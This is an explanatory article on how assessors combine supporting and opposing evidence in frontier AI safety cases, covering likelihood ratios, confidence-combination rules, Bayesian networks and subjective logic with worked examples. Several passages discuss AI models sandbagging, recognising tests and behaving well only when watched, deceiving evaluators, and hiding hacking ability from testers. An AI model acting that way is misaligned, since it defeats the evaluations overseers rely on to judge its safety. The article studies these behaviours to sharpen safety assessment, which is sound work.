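# Combining Evidence For and Against in AI Safety Cases: Numerical Scores and Verbal Verdicts

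## What does it mean to combine evidence for and against a safety claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method later spread to aviation, railways, cars and healthcare. Since 2024, researchers have drafted safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the method in their safety frameworks.

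The evidence about a new model is usually mixed. For example, the model may fail most of a set of hacking exercises, which supports the claim that it is safe to release, while an outside tester with better tools gets further, which opposes the claim. The model may also have seemed to detect that it was being tested, and it can be unclear whether this supports or opposes the claim. The assessor has to reach a single decision, and so needs a combination rule, which is a procedure for turning judgements on separate items into an overall verdict. The verdict a rule can support depends on the claim's exact content and on how each finding affects the claim.

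### A cyber-misuse claim and what it rests on

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a case about hacking. The case's top-level claim, the overall statement it argues for, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The example comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The template sets out an inability argument, meaning that the model could not do the harm even with no safeguards in place. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists three alternatives for more capable systems: safeguards would stop the model (control), the model could do harm but reliably won't (trustworthiness), or credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

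Two narrower claims, called subclaims, directly support the top claim. One is that the system would not "uplift" (raise to a higher level of skill) attackers who use conventional methods. The other is that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.

Nobody can measure the absence of uplift directly, so Goemans and colleagues work in steps towards a narrower claim that a test result can settle, such as that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite. They first pick a risk model, in which a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up, could. They then choose proxy tasks, which are two suites of capture-the-flag exercises where the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. Finally, they run the evaluation.

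Each step down relies on an assumption, which the template writes out as a side-claim. The chosen risk models must cover the ones that matter. The exercises must resemble real attacks closely enough that failure on them means failure in real attacks. The evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. A sound test result supports the top-level claim only if all of these hold. The template assumes some of them without support, such as the claim that it has identified every key reason why a test might understate the model's ability.

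The subclaim about novel attacks needs a different kind of support, since developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues support it with monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this evidence is linked directly to the claim, with no argument for why it is sufficient. Barrett and colleagues partly answer this objection in their expanded version, where developers detect a novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and remove the system within another one. This takes seven days at most if there is no delay between steps. A further claim, based on the historical record, is that no such attack would do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. These details are hypothetical, but they make it much easier to see which part of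 the argument a given finding affects. For example, a successful drill of the emergency protocol supports only the claim that developers can remove the system within one day.

### The risk in the claim and the confidence in it

An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk, so a safety claim often includes a probability. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment window is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. An assessor's confidence is a separate probability, the probability that the claim itself is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability inside the claim "internal" and the assessor's belief in the claim "external".

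Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. In past records, one in twenty such forecasts was wrong, so 95% confidence in this one is reasonable. The 95% describes the forecasting process and its rationale rather than the weather. The forecast itself could also have included a probability.

An assessor can be confident that a risk is below a threshold and still have an overall probability of catastrophe above it, which readers of a risk report can easily miss. For example, she might be 95% confident that the risk of catastrophe is no more than 0.1%, but think it would be 2% if the safety case were wrong (these figures are invented). Her overall probability of catastrophe is then up to 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%. This is almost double the threshold, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the safety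 case is wrong.

Developers can also trade one number against the other. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer might claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all and accept lower confidence, or claim only that the probability of damage above a stated sum stays under a stated ceiling and have higher confidence. Readers therefore learn little from a confidence figure without the exact wording of the claim. The original template has neither number. Goemans and colleagues chose the word "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate quantitative risk thresholds for frontier AI. They treated every claim as simply true once substantiated, and left degrees of confidence to later work.

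### Kinds of objection

A defeater is a specific doubt about a safety case. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) borrowed the idea from the philosophy of argument and sorted defeaters into three kinds by what they attack. Barrett and colleagues use the same kinds for AI.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. In a trial, say, non-experts who use the model break into systems as well as apprentices do. If that result stands, the claim of no uplift is false.
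- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The evaluators ran the exercises on an earlier snapshot of the model, so the scores belong to a different system. The claim may still be true, but these scores no longer support it.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The scores are genuine and come from the right model, but separate exercises may miss what it can do when it combines skills, a worry that Goemans and colleagues list against their own template.

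The distinction between rebutting and undercutting is the most important one for combining evidence. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate it with the example of Harry, who was born in Bermuda and so is presumably a British citizen. Evidence that Harry has renounced his citizenship rebuts this conclusion by showing that it is false. Evidence that both his parents were foreigners not settled in Bermuda undercuts the argument, because his birthplace then no longer makes him British, but he may still have become a citizen some other way.

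Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is an undercutting objection of this sort. Suppose evaluators give a model forty staged chances to sabotage a user's code. It takes none of them, but its written reasoning shows that it believed many of the scenarios were tests. This weakens the forty good results, because a badly disposed model that recognised the tests would have behaved well too. Forty more scenarios of the same kind would not solve the problem. Evaluators should not count the recognition as one bad result against forty good ones, because recognising a test is not misconduct, and a well-disposed model may be just as good at it as a badly disposed one, so the recognition alone hardly distinguishes the two. A bad result keeps most of its force, because a model that sabotages code in a scenario it believes is a test has still sabotaged code, though evaluators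 might wonder whether it treated the scenario as a game.

In an inability argument, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues considered 2024 models very unlikely to be capable of it. They propose checking for it by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, since a model would struggle to keep hiding an ability while being trained directly to show it. They add that fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability, for instance when the worked solutions are poorly suited to the model. Objections of this type therefore bring in further evidence, which can itself be disputed.

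### How much one finding is worth

The likelihood ratio gives a way to state what a finding contributes. It is the probability of the finding if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where E is the finding and C the claim. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 opposes it. At exactly 1 the finding is worthless as evidence, however impressive it looks. The ratio acts on the prior, the probability that the assessor gave the claim before counting the finding. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication: new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of the ratio, which Bloomfield and Rushby call Good's measure, turns the multiplication into addition. Supporting findings then carry positive numbers, opposing findings negative ones, and irrelevant findings zero.

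Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example from ordinary software testing, where the claim is that a program is correct. They suppose a 99% chance that the specification is right, a 99% chance that the program is correct if the specification is right, and a 50% chance that it is correct if the specification is wrong. The prior probability that the program is correct is therefore 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 98.51%. They report that a correct program has a 98.53% chance of passing its tests and an incorrect one has a 33.07% chance. If the program passes, confidence that it is correct rises to 99.49%.

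Nearly all of the final 99.49% confidence was there before anyone ran a test. The likelihood ratio for a pass is only 98.53 / 33.07, or about 3 (0.47 as a base-10 logarithm), because an incorrect program still passes about one time in three. The pass moved the odds from about 66 to 1 to about 197 to 1, which raised confidence by less than one percentage point. On the same evidence, an assessor who started from 50% would have ended at 75%, and one who started from 10% would have ended at 25%.

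A failed test is much stronger evidence in this model. Its ratio is 1.47 / 66.93, or roughly 46 to 1 against the claim, and it lowers confidence to 59.21%. The program is still more likely correct than not, again because of the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby also partly blame a poor test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is right. They then rerun the model with testing allowed only when the specification rates highly for testability. An incorrect program now passes 13.33% of the time, and the ratio for a pass rises to about 7.5. This makes the test more than twice as informative, but the final confidence barely shows it, rising only to 99.85% after a pass.

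The inputs are not realistic, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as "plucked from the air". One output, 33.07%, also does not fit the printed inputs. In their table, an incorrect program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, so the combined rate must lie between 5% and 30%. Calculating it from the printed tables gives about 14%, which would make the ratio about 7 and the final confidence 99.8%. With either figure, high confidence after the evidence may only reflect high confidence before it. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about AI.

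### The same question for a system card

AI developers publish a system card with a new model, a document that collects test results, often including results from attempts to catch the model in deception. Suppose the claim is that the model is not deceptive. A reassuring result supports this claim only if a deceptive model would be less likely to produce it. If both kinds of model are equally likely to produce it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a hundred pages of such results should not change the reader's confidence in the claim.

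An invented example shows how evaluation awareness weakens test evidence. Suppose an honest model passes every test, while a deceptive one passes every test it recognises and half of the rest. If the deceptive model recognises no tests, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of honesty, and ten independent passes multiply to 1,024. Starting from even odds, that gives 99.9% confidence that the model is honest. If the deceptive model recognises nine tests in ten, it passes 95% of all tests, so each pass has a ratio of about 1.05 and ten passes multiply to about 1.7, which gives 63% confidence. An assessor who instead keeps the 1,024 and counts awareness as a single opposing item, with a ratio of, say, 1 to 4, gets a total of 256 and 99.6% confidence. This is a mistake because awareness lowers the ratio of every pass. Even 63% is probably too high, because a model that recognises one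 staged scene is likely to recognise others like it, in which case the passes are not independent.

A ratio can also fall towards 1 even if the model isn't scheming. If a developer runs the same evaluations on successive snapshots during training and keeps adjusting until the results look good, the model it releases will pass. That model may have learned the behaviour the evaluations were meant to detect, or it may have learned to behave well on those cases and few others.

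A good test result is evidence against deception only if a deceptive model would be less likely to produce it than an honest one. A developer can seek such results in several ways. It can hold some tests back until training is over. It can report how early snapshots behaved, since a deceptive model would probably have slipped before it learned to hide. Or it can show that the model lacks the ability to deceive consistently, even after training meant to bring that ability out. Without such results, a reader may still trust the model, perhaps from experience with its predecessors, but that trust is part of the prior and the system card has not added to it.

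### Balance and amount

A likelihood ratio measures the balance of evidence, meaning which way the evidence points and how strongly, but not how much evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction and called the amount of evidence its "weight".

Suppose one model refuses 9 of 10 harmful requests and another refuses 900 of 1,000. Both refuse 90%. If each model then complies with the next ten requests, the first rate drops to 45% and the second to 89%. Similarly, an assessor can be 50% confident in a safety claim because she has no evidence or because she has a lot of conflicting evidence. More testing is the obvious remedy in the first case, but in the second it may do little until somebody explains the conflict.

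Goodenough and colleagues propose a measure of the amount of evidence, which they call Baconian probability after Francis Bacon. The assessor lists the reasons for doubting a claim and counts how many the evidence has eliminated. In their example, a program has four blocks of code and one successful test runs three of them, so confidence that no block contains a glaring error is 3/4. They warn against reading this as 75%, because it means that three of four known doubts are gone and information on the fourth is missing. For the same reason, 2/4 does not reduce to 1/2. A score of 0/4 means that nobody has looked yet, not that the claim is false. If a reviewer thinks of a fifth doubt, 3/4 becomes 3/5, even though no test result has changed. Used as a plain count, the measure counts trivial and serious doubts equally, so it cannot replace a judgement of the balance of evidence.

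The terminology here is misleading. Barrett and colleagues list a formula under Keynes's name, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability after the evidence to the probability before it. That formula shows how far a finding moved belief, so it measures balance, not how thoroughly a developer has looked for evidence.

### Two families of combination rule

Rules for reaching the overall verdict are either numerical or qualitative. Numerical rules assign a probability, weight or score to each item, then combine them by multiplying confidences, averaging them, adding up doubts or multiplying likelihood ratios. Under qualitative rules, the assessor judges which objections remain unresolved and whether the developer can accept them, then gives a verbal verdict such as "very low risk". Bloomfield and Rushby sort unresolved concerns by whether their risk, individually and combined, stays below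 a threshold, so ten minor warnings from an automatic code checker might be tolerable but a hundred might not. Their method, Assurance 2.0, uses both kinds of rule, considering logic and objections first and probabilities afterwards. The two kinds tend to fail in different ways. In a numerical scheme, many favourable results can outweigh an objection that the assessor has scored as just another item, as in the system-card arithmetic above. Under a strict qualitative rule, one unresolved objection can hold up the verdict however much evidence there is against it.

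## How do numerical schemes combine several supporting arguments?

A claim in a safety case (the parent claim) usually rests on several subclaims. A numerical scheme combines the assessor's confidence in each subclaim into one figure for the parent claim. The assessor starts at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports the claims directly, and works upwards one step at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven rules for a single step, which give results from 55% to 99.7% for the same three subclaims. Most of this spread comes from whether the parent claim needs every subclaim to be true and how much the subclaims tend to fail together, neither of which is included in the confidence figures.

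### When the parent claim needs every subclaim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, offered assessors a choice of two rules. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence in parent = c1 × c2 × … × cn

Multiplying the confidences is exact if the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning that one is true would not change the assessor's confidence in the others. This assumption fits a subclaim and its side-claim. For example, engineers may claim that a program contains no unreachable code because their tests covered the code thoroughly, with the side-claim that they measured coverage on the code that actually runs. Whether they measured the right code depends little on how thorough the tests were. With 80% confidence in the coverage, 90% in the side-claim and 95% in the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code, the product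 is 68.4%.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts instead:

confidence in parent ≥ 1 − (d1 + d2 + … + dn), or 0 if the doubts add up to more than 1

where each d is one minus the matching c. It needs no assumption about dependence, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the failures are independent. In fact it is exact when no two failures can occur together, since independent failures sometimes coincide and the sum then counts them twice.

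Sum of doubts is suitable when the assessor cannot tell how the subclaims are related. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a system has to keep its tasks apart in both time and memory. The two requirements are logically separate, but the same operating-system kernel may enforce both, which would make the subclaims more likely to hold or fail together. The true confidence would then be higher than the product of the two individual confidences, and sum of doubts would give an estimate that is safe but too low.

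### Seven numbers at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of the cyber-misuse case, the claim that developers can detect a novel attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline within seven days. An assessor has to supply seven probabilities, three for the evidence for the separate deadlines, three for side-claims about that evidence, and one for the side-claim that no time is lost between stages.

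For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven probabilities has to be about 99.3% (99.286% by sum of doubts, from 0.95 = 7p − 6, and 99.270% by product, from 0.95 = p⁷). The two rules give nearly the same result here because small doubts rarely coincide. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, particularly for forecasts such as whether executives would follow a shutdown protocol that costs them money. The fragment is also only a small part of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, a case with a hundred such inputs would need about 99.95% for each.

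The rules give more divergent results when the inputs are weaker. Barrett and colleagues also work through hypothetical values that give 48% confidence in the detection deadline, 81% in the revision deadline and 56% in the removal deadline. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0. The product is 21.8%, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby quote. Barrett and colleagues' own total is 17%, because they also multiply by the 80% they assigned to the no-delay side-claim.

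The 21.8% is the confidence that the team will meet all three deadlines, but the developers asked whether the system would be offline within seven days. That is more likely, because a team that missed a deadline could still finish within the week, for example if it took two days to detect an attack and three to revise the safety case.

The calculation is more useful for comparing possible improvements. In Barrett and colleagues' example, if the probability based on the detection evidence rises from 60% to 85%, the total rises from 17% to 25%. If the corresponding probability for removal rises from 80% to 90%, the total rises only to 20%. Developers can use these comparisons to decide what to work on first, even if they don't believe any of the totals.

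### Why Bloomfield and Rushby gave up the two rules as defaults

Under either rule, confidence falls as the argument grows. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an argument in which every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, with 99% confidence in everything at the bottom. The product rule gives a confidence of 0.96 one level up, then 0.85, 0.52 and 0.07 at the next three levels. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero confidence at the fourth level.

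The product rule also gives the same result however the developer arranges the steps of the argument, because it just multiplies all the probabilities at the bottom to get confidence in the top-level claim. Adding a step with any doubt in it lowers that confidence unless confidence rises elsewhere, so a more thorough case can score worse even when it deserves more trust. For example, under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers working on less critical software may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must go through an intermediate set of low-level requirements, which takes more evidence and justifies more trust. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for such cases with an adjustment factor.

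By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. They think the rules follow the logic of an argument too closely. Logically, an argument step joins its subclaims with "and", so the assessor must accept all of them. But a developer may have included two subclaims because they deal with different hazards, or because each makes up for weaknesses in the other, and the probability should depend on the reason. They keep the old rules as supplementary checks, because a sharp drop in the total shows the assessor where an argument has a weak subclaim or very many subclaims.

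### Rules for other kinds of support

Their newer rules represent all the ways the parent claim might be false as an area. Each subclaim eliminates part of that area, and confidence in the parent claim depends on how much of it the subclaims eliminate together.

The **product of doubts** combines different methods that support the same claim, such as testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of a program without running it). If the methods' failures are independent, the remaining doubt is the product of their separate doubts (d1 to dn), and the combined confidence is 1 − d1 × d2 × … × dn. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the doubts are 5% and 10%, their product is 0.5%, and the combined confidence is 99.5%.

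The **maximum** rule applies when one subclaim eliminates nothing that another has not already eliminated, as when a second team of testers repeats some of the first team's attacks. Confidence is then the larger of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but the rule gives a cautious lower bound when several arguments each support the claim and nobody can show that they are independent.

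A weighted average can combine subclaims that each cover a different part of the parent claim's scope, and a plain average is the same calculation with equal weights. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This calculation is right if the system will face exactly one of the three situations. If it may face all of them during its life and must survive each, the parent claim needs every subclaim to hold, and multiplying the three confidences gives only about 68%.

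In a **conditional chain**, each subclaim builds on the ones before it. The assessor multiplies confidence in the first by confidence in the second given the first, then by confidence in the third given both. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the incident-response example, where the revision deadline runs from when someone detects an attack and the removal deadline runs from when the safety claim becomes false. They conclude that the product, 21.8%, is exact in this case.

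That conclusion holds only if the assessors estimated each figure assuming that the earlier stages had worked. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may cover all three stages. Good detection would then be a sign of a capable team and should raise confidence in the revision. If the assessors did not already allow for this in the 81% and 56%, the chance of meeting all three deadlines could be as high as 48%, the confidence in the weakest stage.

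### Three subclaims and seven answers

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all seven rules to subclaims held with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the conditional chain, they also use 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 for the third given the first two.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption about dependence | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | None | 0.55 |
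| Product of confidences | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | Subclaims are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | Each figure allows for the ones before it | 0.761 |
| Plain average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | Separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 | Separate parts of unequal weight | 0.86 (printed as 0.865) |
| Maximum | Largest of the three | Complete overlap | 0.90 |
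| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | Doubts are independent | 0.997 |

Six of the published results are correct. The exception is the weighted average, published as 0.865, because the printed weights and confidences give 0.86. Getting 0.865 requires swapping the last two confidences, so that 0.85 has a weight of 0.3 and 0.80 has a weight of 0.2. The difference of 0.005 doesn't matter in practice.

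The results fall into three groups. If the parent claim needs every subclaim, confidence in it cannot exceed the weakest subclaim's 0.80. If each subclaim supports the parent on its own, confidence cannot fall below the strongest subclaim's 0.90. An average always lies between these two figures. The inputs also mean something different in the averages, where 0.90 is confidence about only one part of the area. Because the rules apply to different arguments, no assumption about dependence can make the results at the top of the table agree with those at the bottom.

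### How much independence is worth

Within each group, the remaining variation comes from how the schemes treat dependence between arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two subclaims that each give 49% confidence in the same parent claim. If the subclaims eliminate exactly the same doubts, the combined confidence is 49%. If they eliminate entirely different doubts, it is 98%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.51 × 0.51, or 74%. Each subclaim gives 49% in all three cases, so the assessor needs separate information about how much the doubts overlap.

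Bloomfield and Rushby add that there is less room for error when confidence in each subclaim is high. This is true of confidence but misleading about doubt, which matters more for safety. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, their combined confidence is 95% with total overlap and 99.5% with independence, a gap of less than five percentage points. But the remaining doubt falls from 5% to 0.5%, a tenfold difference. In the 49% example, the difference is only about twofold.

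Shared causes of failure are easy to imagine for an AI model. Suppose that a developer and an outside laboratory each test a model for hacking ability, and that each result gives 90% confidence that the ability is absent. Product of doubts gives 99%. Now suppose that there is a 5% chance that the model hid its ability from both testers, and that the rest of each tester's doubt is independent. The combined confidence is then 94.7%, and further tests that the model can fool in the same way will never bring it above 95%. (These figures are invented.)

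The product-of-doubts rule can also count the same prior twice, because each confidence figure already includes it. If an assessor was 90% confident before seeing any evidence and is still 90% confident after the static analysis alone, she has learned nothing from the analysis. Testing alone gave her 95% confidence, so her combined confidence should also be 95%, but the rule gives 99.5%.

### What the choice of rule demands of the assessor

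An assessor who chooses a rule for each argument step must know why the developer grouped those subclaims, and must then defend the choice. For an average, she must show that the parts cover everything without overlapping and that the weights reflect the risk. For a conditional chain, she must estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby put these conditions into a side-claim and multiply the combined score by the assessor's confidence in that side-claim. If she does not know how the subclaims are related, they suggest trying several possibilities and investigating further if the score changes much.

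Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim can produce odd results. In the example with testing and static analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. This lowers the total from 99.5% to about 89.6%, below the 95% from testing alone. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But if the methods overlap completely, testing still gives 95% confidence. Weighing the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The multiplication treats the parent claim as certainly false whenever the side-claim fails, which makes sense for some side-claims but not this one.

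The new freedom mostly raises the figures. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the sum of doubts and the product, which are 0.55 and 0.612 for the three subclaims in the table. The other five rules all give more than 0.612. A developer who wants a high figure therefore has an incentive to describe its arguments as independent lines of support, and a reader who sees only the combined figure cannot tell whether they are independent.

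Bloomfield and Rushby guard against misuse mainly by leaving probabilities until last in Assurance 2.0. They rely on this order to answer counterexamples that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA built against earlier numerical schemes. The order should stop an average from hiding a subclaim that nobody believes. It helps less against a mistaken belief in independence, because an argument can be logically sound whether or not independence holds.

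### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network (or Bayesian belief network) is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts depend on which. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the facts that point to it. Software uses these tables to calculate how probable each fact is, and updates the results when the assessor sets any fact to true or false.

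The figures in Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing example come from such a network. Treated as an ordinary argument, the example has three subclaims: the specification is correct (99%), the test oracle is correct (92%) and the program passed its tests (97%). Their plain average is 96%. The network has arrows from the specification to both the program and the oracle because engineers derive both from it, so a mistake in the specification can cause errors in both.

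Treating errors as independent can greatly understate the chance that they occur together. Bloomfield and Rushby's published probabilities imply a chance of about 0.54% that the program and the oracle are both wrong. Multiplying the two separate chances of error gives about 0.09%, one sixth as much. This combination is dangerous because a bad oracle makes an incorrect program much more likely to pass its tests, and none of the simple rules would reveal this danger.

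Even this small network requires estimates of nine probabilities, while the average needed three. The second version, which also rates the specification for testability, needs thirteen. Software cannot produce such a network automatically from the safety case, because the safety case does not record how its subclaims depend on one another.

Some earlier schemes did generate networks from arguments by a fixed recipe. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, gave one formula for alternative support and another for subclaims that the parent needs together. For two alternative arguments B and C, confidence in the parent is

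p·B + q·C − p·q·B·C

where p and q are the assessor's confidence in the inferences from B and from C. With p and q both equal to 1, this is product of doubts, so arguments at 50% and 75% give 87.5%. But the only arrows run from the supporting arguments to the parent, so the network cannot represent a shared cause behind B and C. Bloomfield and Rushby make this complaint about another automatically generated scheme, which in their view takes on the complexity of Bayesian networks without the main benefit.

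They recommend the simple rules by default and a network for steps where the subclaims have complicated dependencies. For common combinations of methods, such as a particular kind of testing with static analysis, they would rather researchers worked out and justified a theory of the combination once. Safety practitioners may need persuading. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. That one had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

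### A semantics for whole arguments

Choosing rules step by step does not settle how to treat a complete argument, including its assumptions, consistently. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a scheme that assigns a numerical state to every element of the argument and a mathematical operation to every link. The scheme is compositional, meaning that confidence in the whole argument follows from its parts and how they connect.

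The scheme uses subjective logic, which replaces a single probability with an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An opinion reflects both the amount of evidence and its balance. With no observations, belief and disbelief are both 0 and uncertainty is 1. With 50 observations for a claim and 50 against it, belief and disbelief are both about 0.49 and uncertainty is about 0.02.

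Herd and colleagues choose how to combine opinions according to the purpose of each argument step. If a parent goal needs all its subgoals, they use a form of multiplication, and if any one of several alternatives would do, they use the corresponding "or" operation. When several sources bear on the same claim, the assessor fuses their opinions, which reduces uncertainty if the sources are independent and averages the opinions if they are not. A weighted version allows for sources that deserve different amounts of confidence. Every link also needs two further opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if it is false, to make the strength of the inference explicit.

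Herd and colleagues work through a small argument with three pieces of evidence, which have belief values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top-level goal then has belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the goal reaches only 0.86, because they give each inference an uncertainty of 0.05 and these uncertainties accumulate between the evidence and the goal.

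One subgoal in the example has no evidence, but this does not weaken the argument. Herd and colleagues treat the subgoal as a second, independent source for a claim that already has support, and fusing an opinion of 0.86 belief with pure uncertainty leaves belief at 0.86. If the parent goal had needed both subgoals, belief in the pair would have been about 0.29. How the assessor classifies the step therefore matters as much here as in the table of seven rules.

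Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption behind several of their operations will often not hold, for instance when multiple metrics come from the same dataset or the same AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of such overlap to future work. Experts must also supply more opinions as the argument grows, and the values in the example are illustrative. Before this proposal appeared, Bloomfield and Rushby had judged an earlier scheme that applied subjective logic to whole arguments a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, where no disbelief remains to be combined in the final calculation.

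## How do numerical schemes count evidence against the claim?

The rules for combining subclaims start from confidence in each one, so a finding that the claim is false can count only by lowering one of those figures. Other schemes combine evidence for and against the claim in one calculation, by adding scores, adding logarithms of likelihood ratios, dividing belief between "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown", or drawing a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve schemes for safety cases. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. The argument graphs come from a separate field, computational argumentation.

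### Weighted sums

The weighted-average scheme is Yamamoto's, from 2015. The assessor scores each piece of evidence on a five-point scale: −2 (strongly unsatisfied), −1 (unsatisfied), 0 (unknown), 1 (satisfied) or 2 (strongly satisfied). A claim with one piece of evidence takes over its score. A claim with several subclaims gets

P = Q1 × R1 + Q2 × R2 + … + Qk × Rk

where the Rs are the subclaims' scores and the Qs are weights that add up to 1.

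In Yamamoto's own example, strong support offsets a serious objection. The claim that a system for managing devices on a local network is secure depends on event monitoring, access control and encryption. The first two score 2. Encryption scores −2, because the system sends its messages in plain text. With weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, the security claim scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, which is better than "satisfied".

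The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer's hacking exercises and its monitoring plan both score 2, while an outside laboratory's successful attack scores −2. Equal weights give a total of 0.67. If the attack has weight w and everything else scores 2, the total is 2 − 4w, which drops below "satisfied" only when w exceeds a quarter and below zero only when w exceeds a half. The verdict depends on the weight, and Yamamoto gives no method for choosing it.

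Bloomfield and Rushby complain that Yamamoto doesn't justify the formula either. They use the same arithmetic, but only for subclaims that cover separate parts of the parent claim. The published formula is also unclear because it contains two sets of weights. Graydon and Holloway drop one set, Bloomfield and Rushby drop the other, and they all arrive at the same sum.

A score of 0 is supposed to mean "unknown", but a 2 and a −2 with equal weights also average 0, so a claim with strong evidence on both sides gets the same score as one that nobody has tested.

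The scheme has no natural place for an undercutting objection, which attacks the step from evidence to claim. Graydon and Holloway point out that in this scheme and two of the belief-function schemes below, the assessor scores the evidence itself, not how well it supports a particular claim. Results from short exercises may be excellent evidence that a model fails such exercises and poor evidence that it can't carry out a long attack, but they get a single score. The assessor can lower that score by hand, but the method does not prompt her to.

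### Adding logarithms of likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios solve the problem of what the weights mean. The assessor adds their logarithms to the logarithm of the prior odds:

log(new odds) = log(prior odds) + log(LR1) + log(LR2) + …

Suppose an assessor starts from even odds, with a logarithm of 0, that a model cannot help non-experts with hacking. She then counts three findings (the figures are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10):

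- The model fails the developer's exercises, which is ten times as likely if the claim is true: +1.00.
- Expert testers get no useful help from it, which is five times as likely if the claim is true: +0.70.
- An outside laboratory gets it to complete a realistic attack, which is twenty times as likely if the claim is false: −1.30.

The total is 0.40, which means odds of 2.5 to 1 and 71% confidence.

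This addition is correct only if each ratio allows for the findings already counted. If the expert testers used the same weak tools as the exercises, a model that had failed the exercises would probably have failed with the experts too, even if it had the ability. The ratio for the second finding given the first might then be only 1.2, or +0.08. The total becomes −0.22 and confidence in the claim falls to about 38%, whereas double-counting had put it above 50%.

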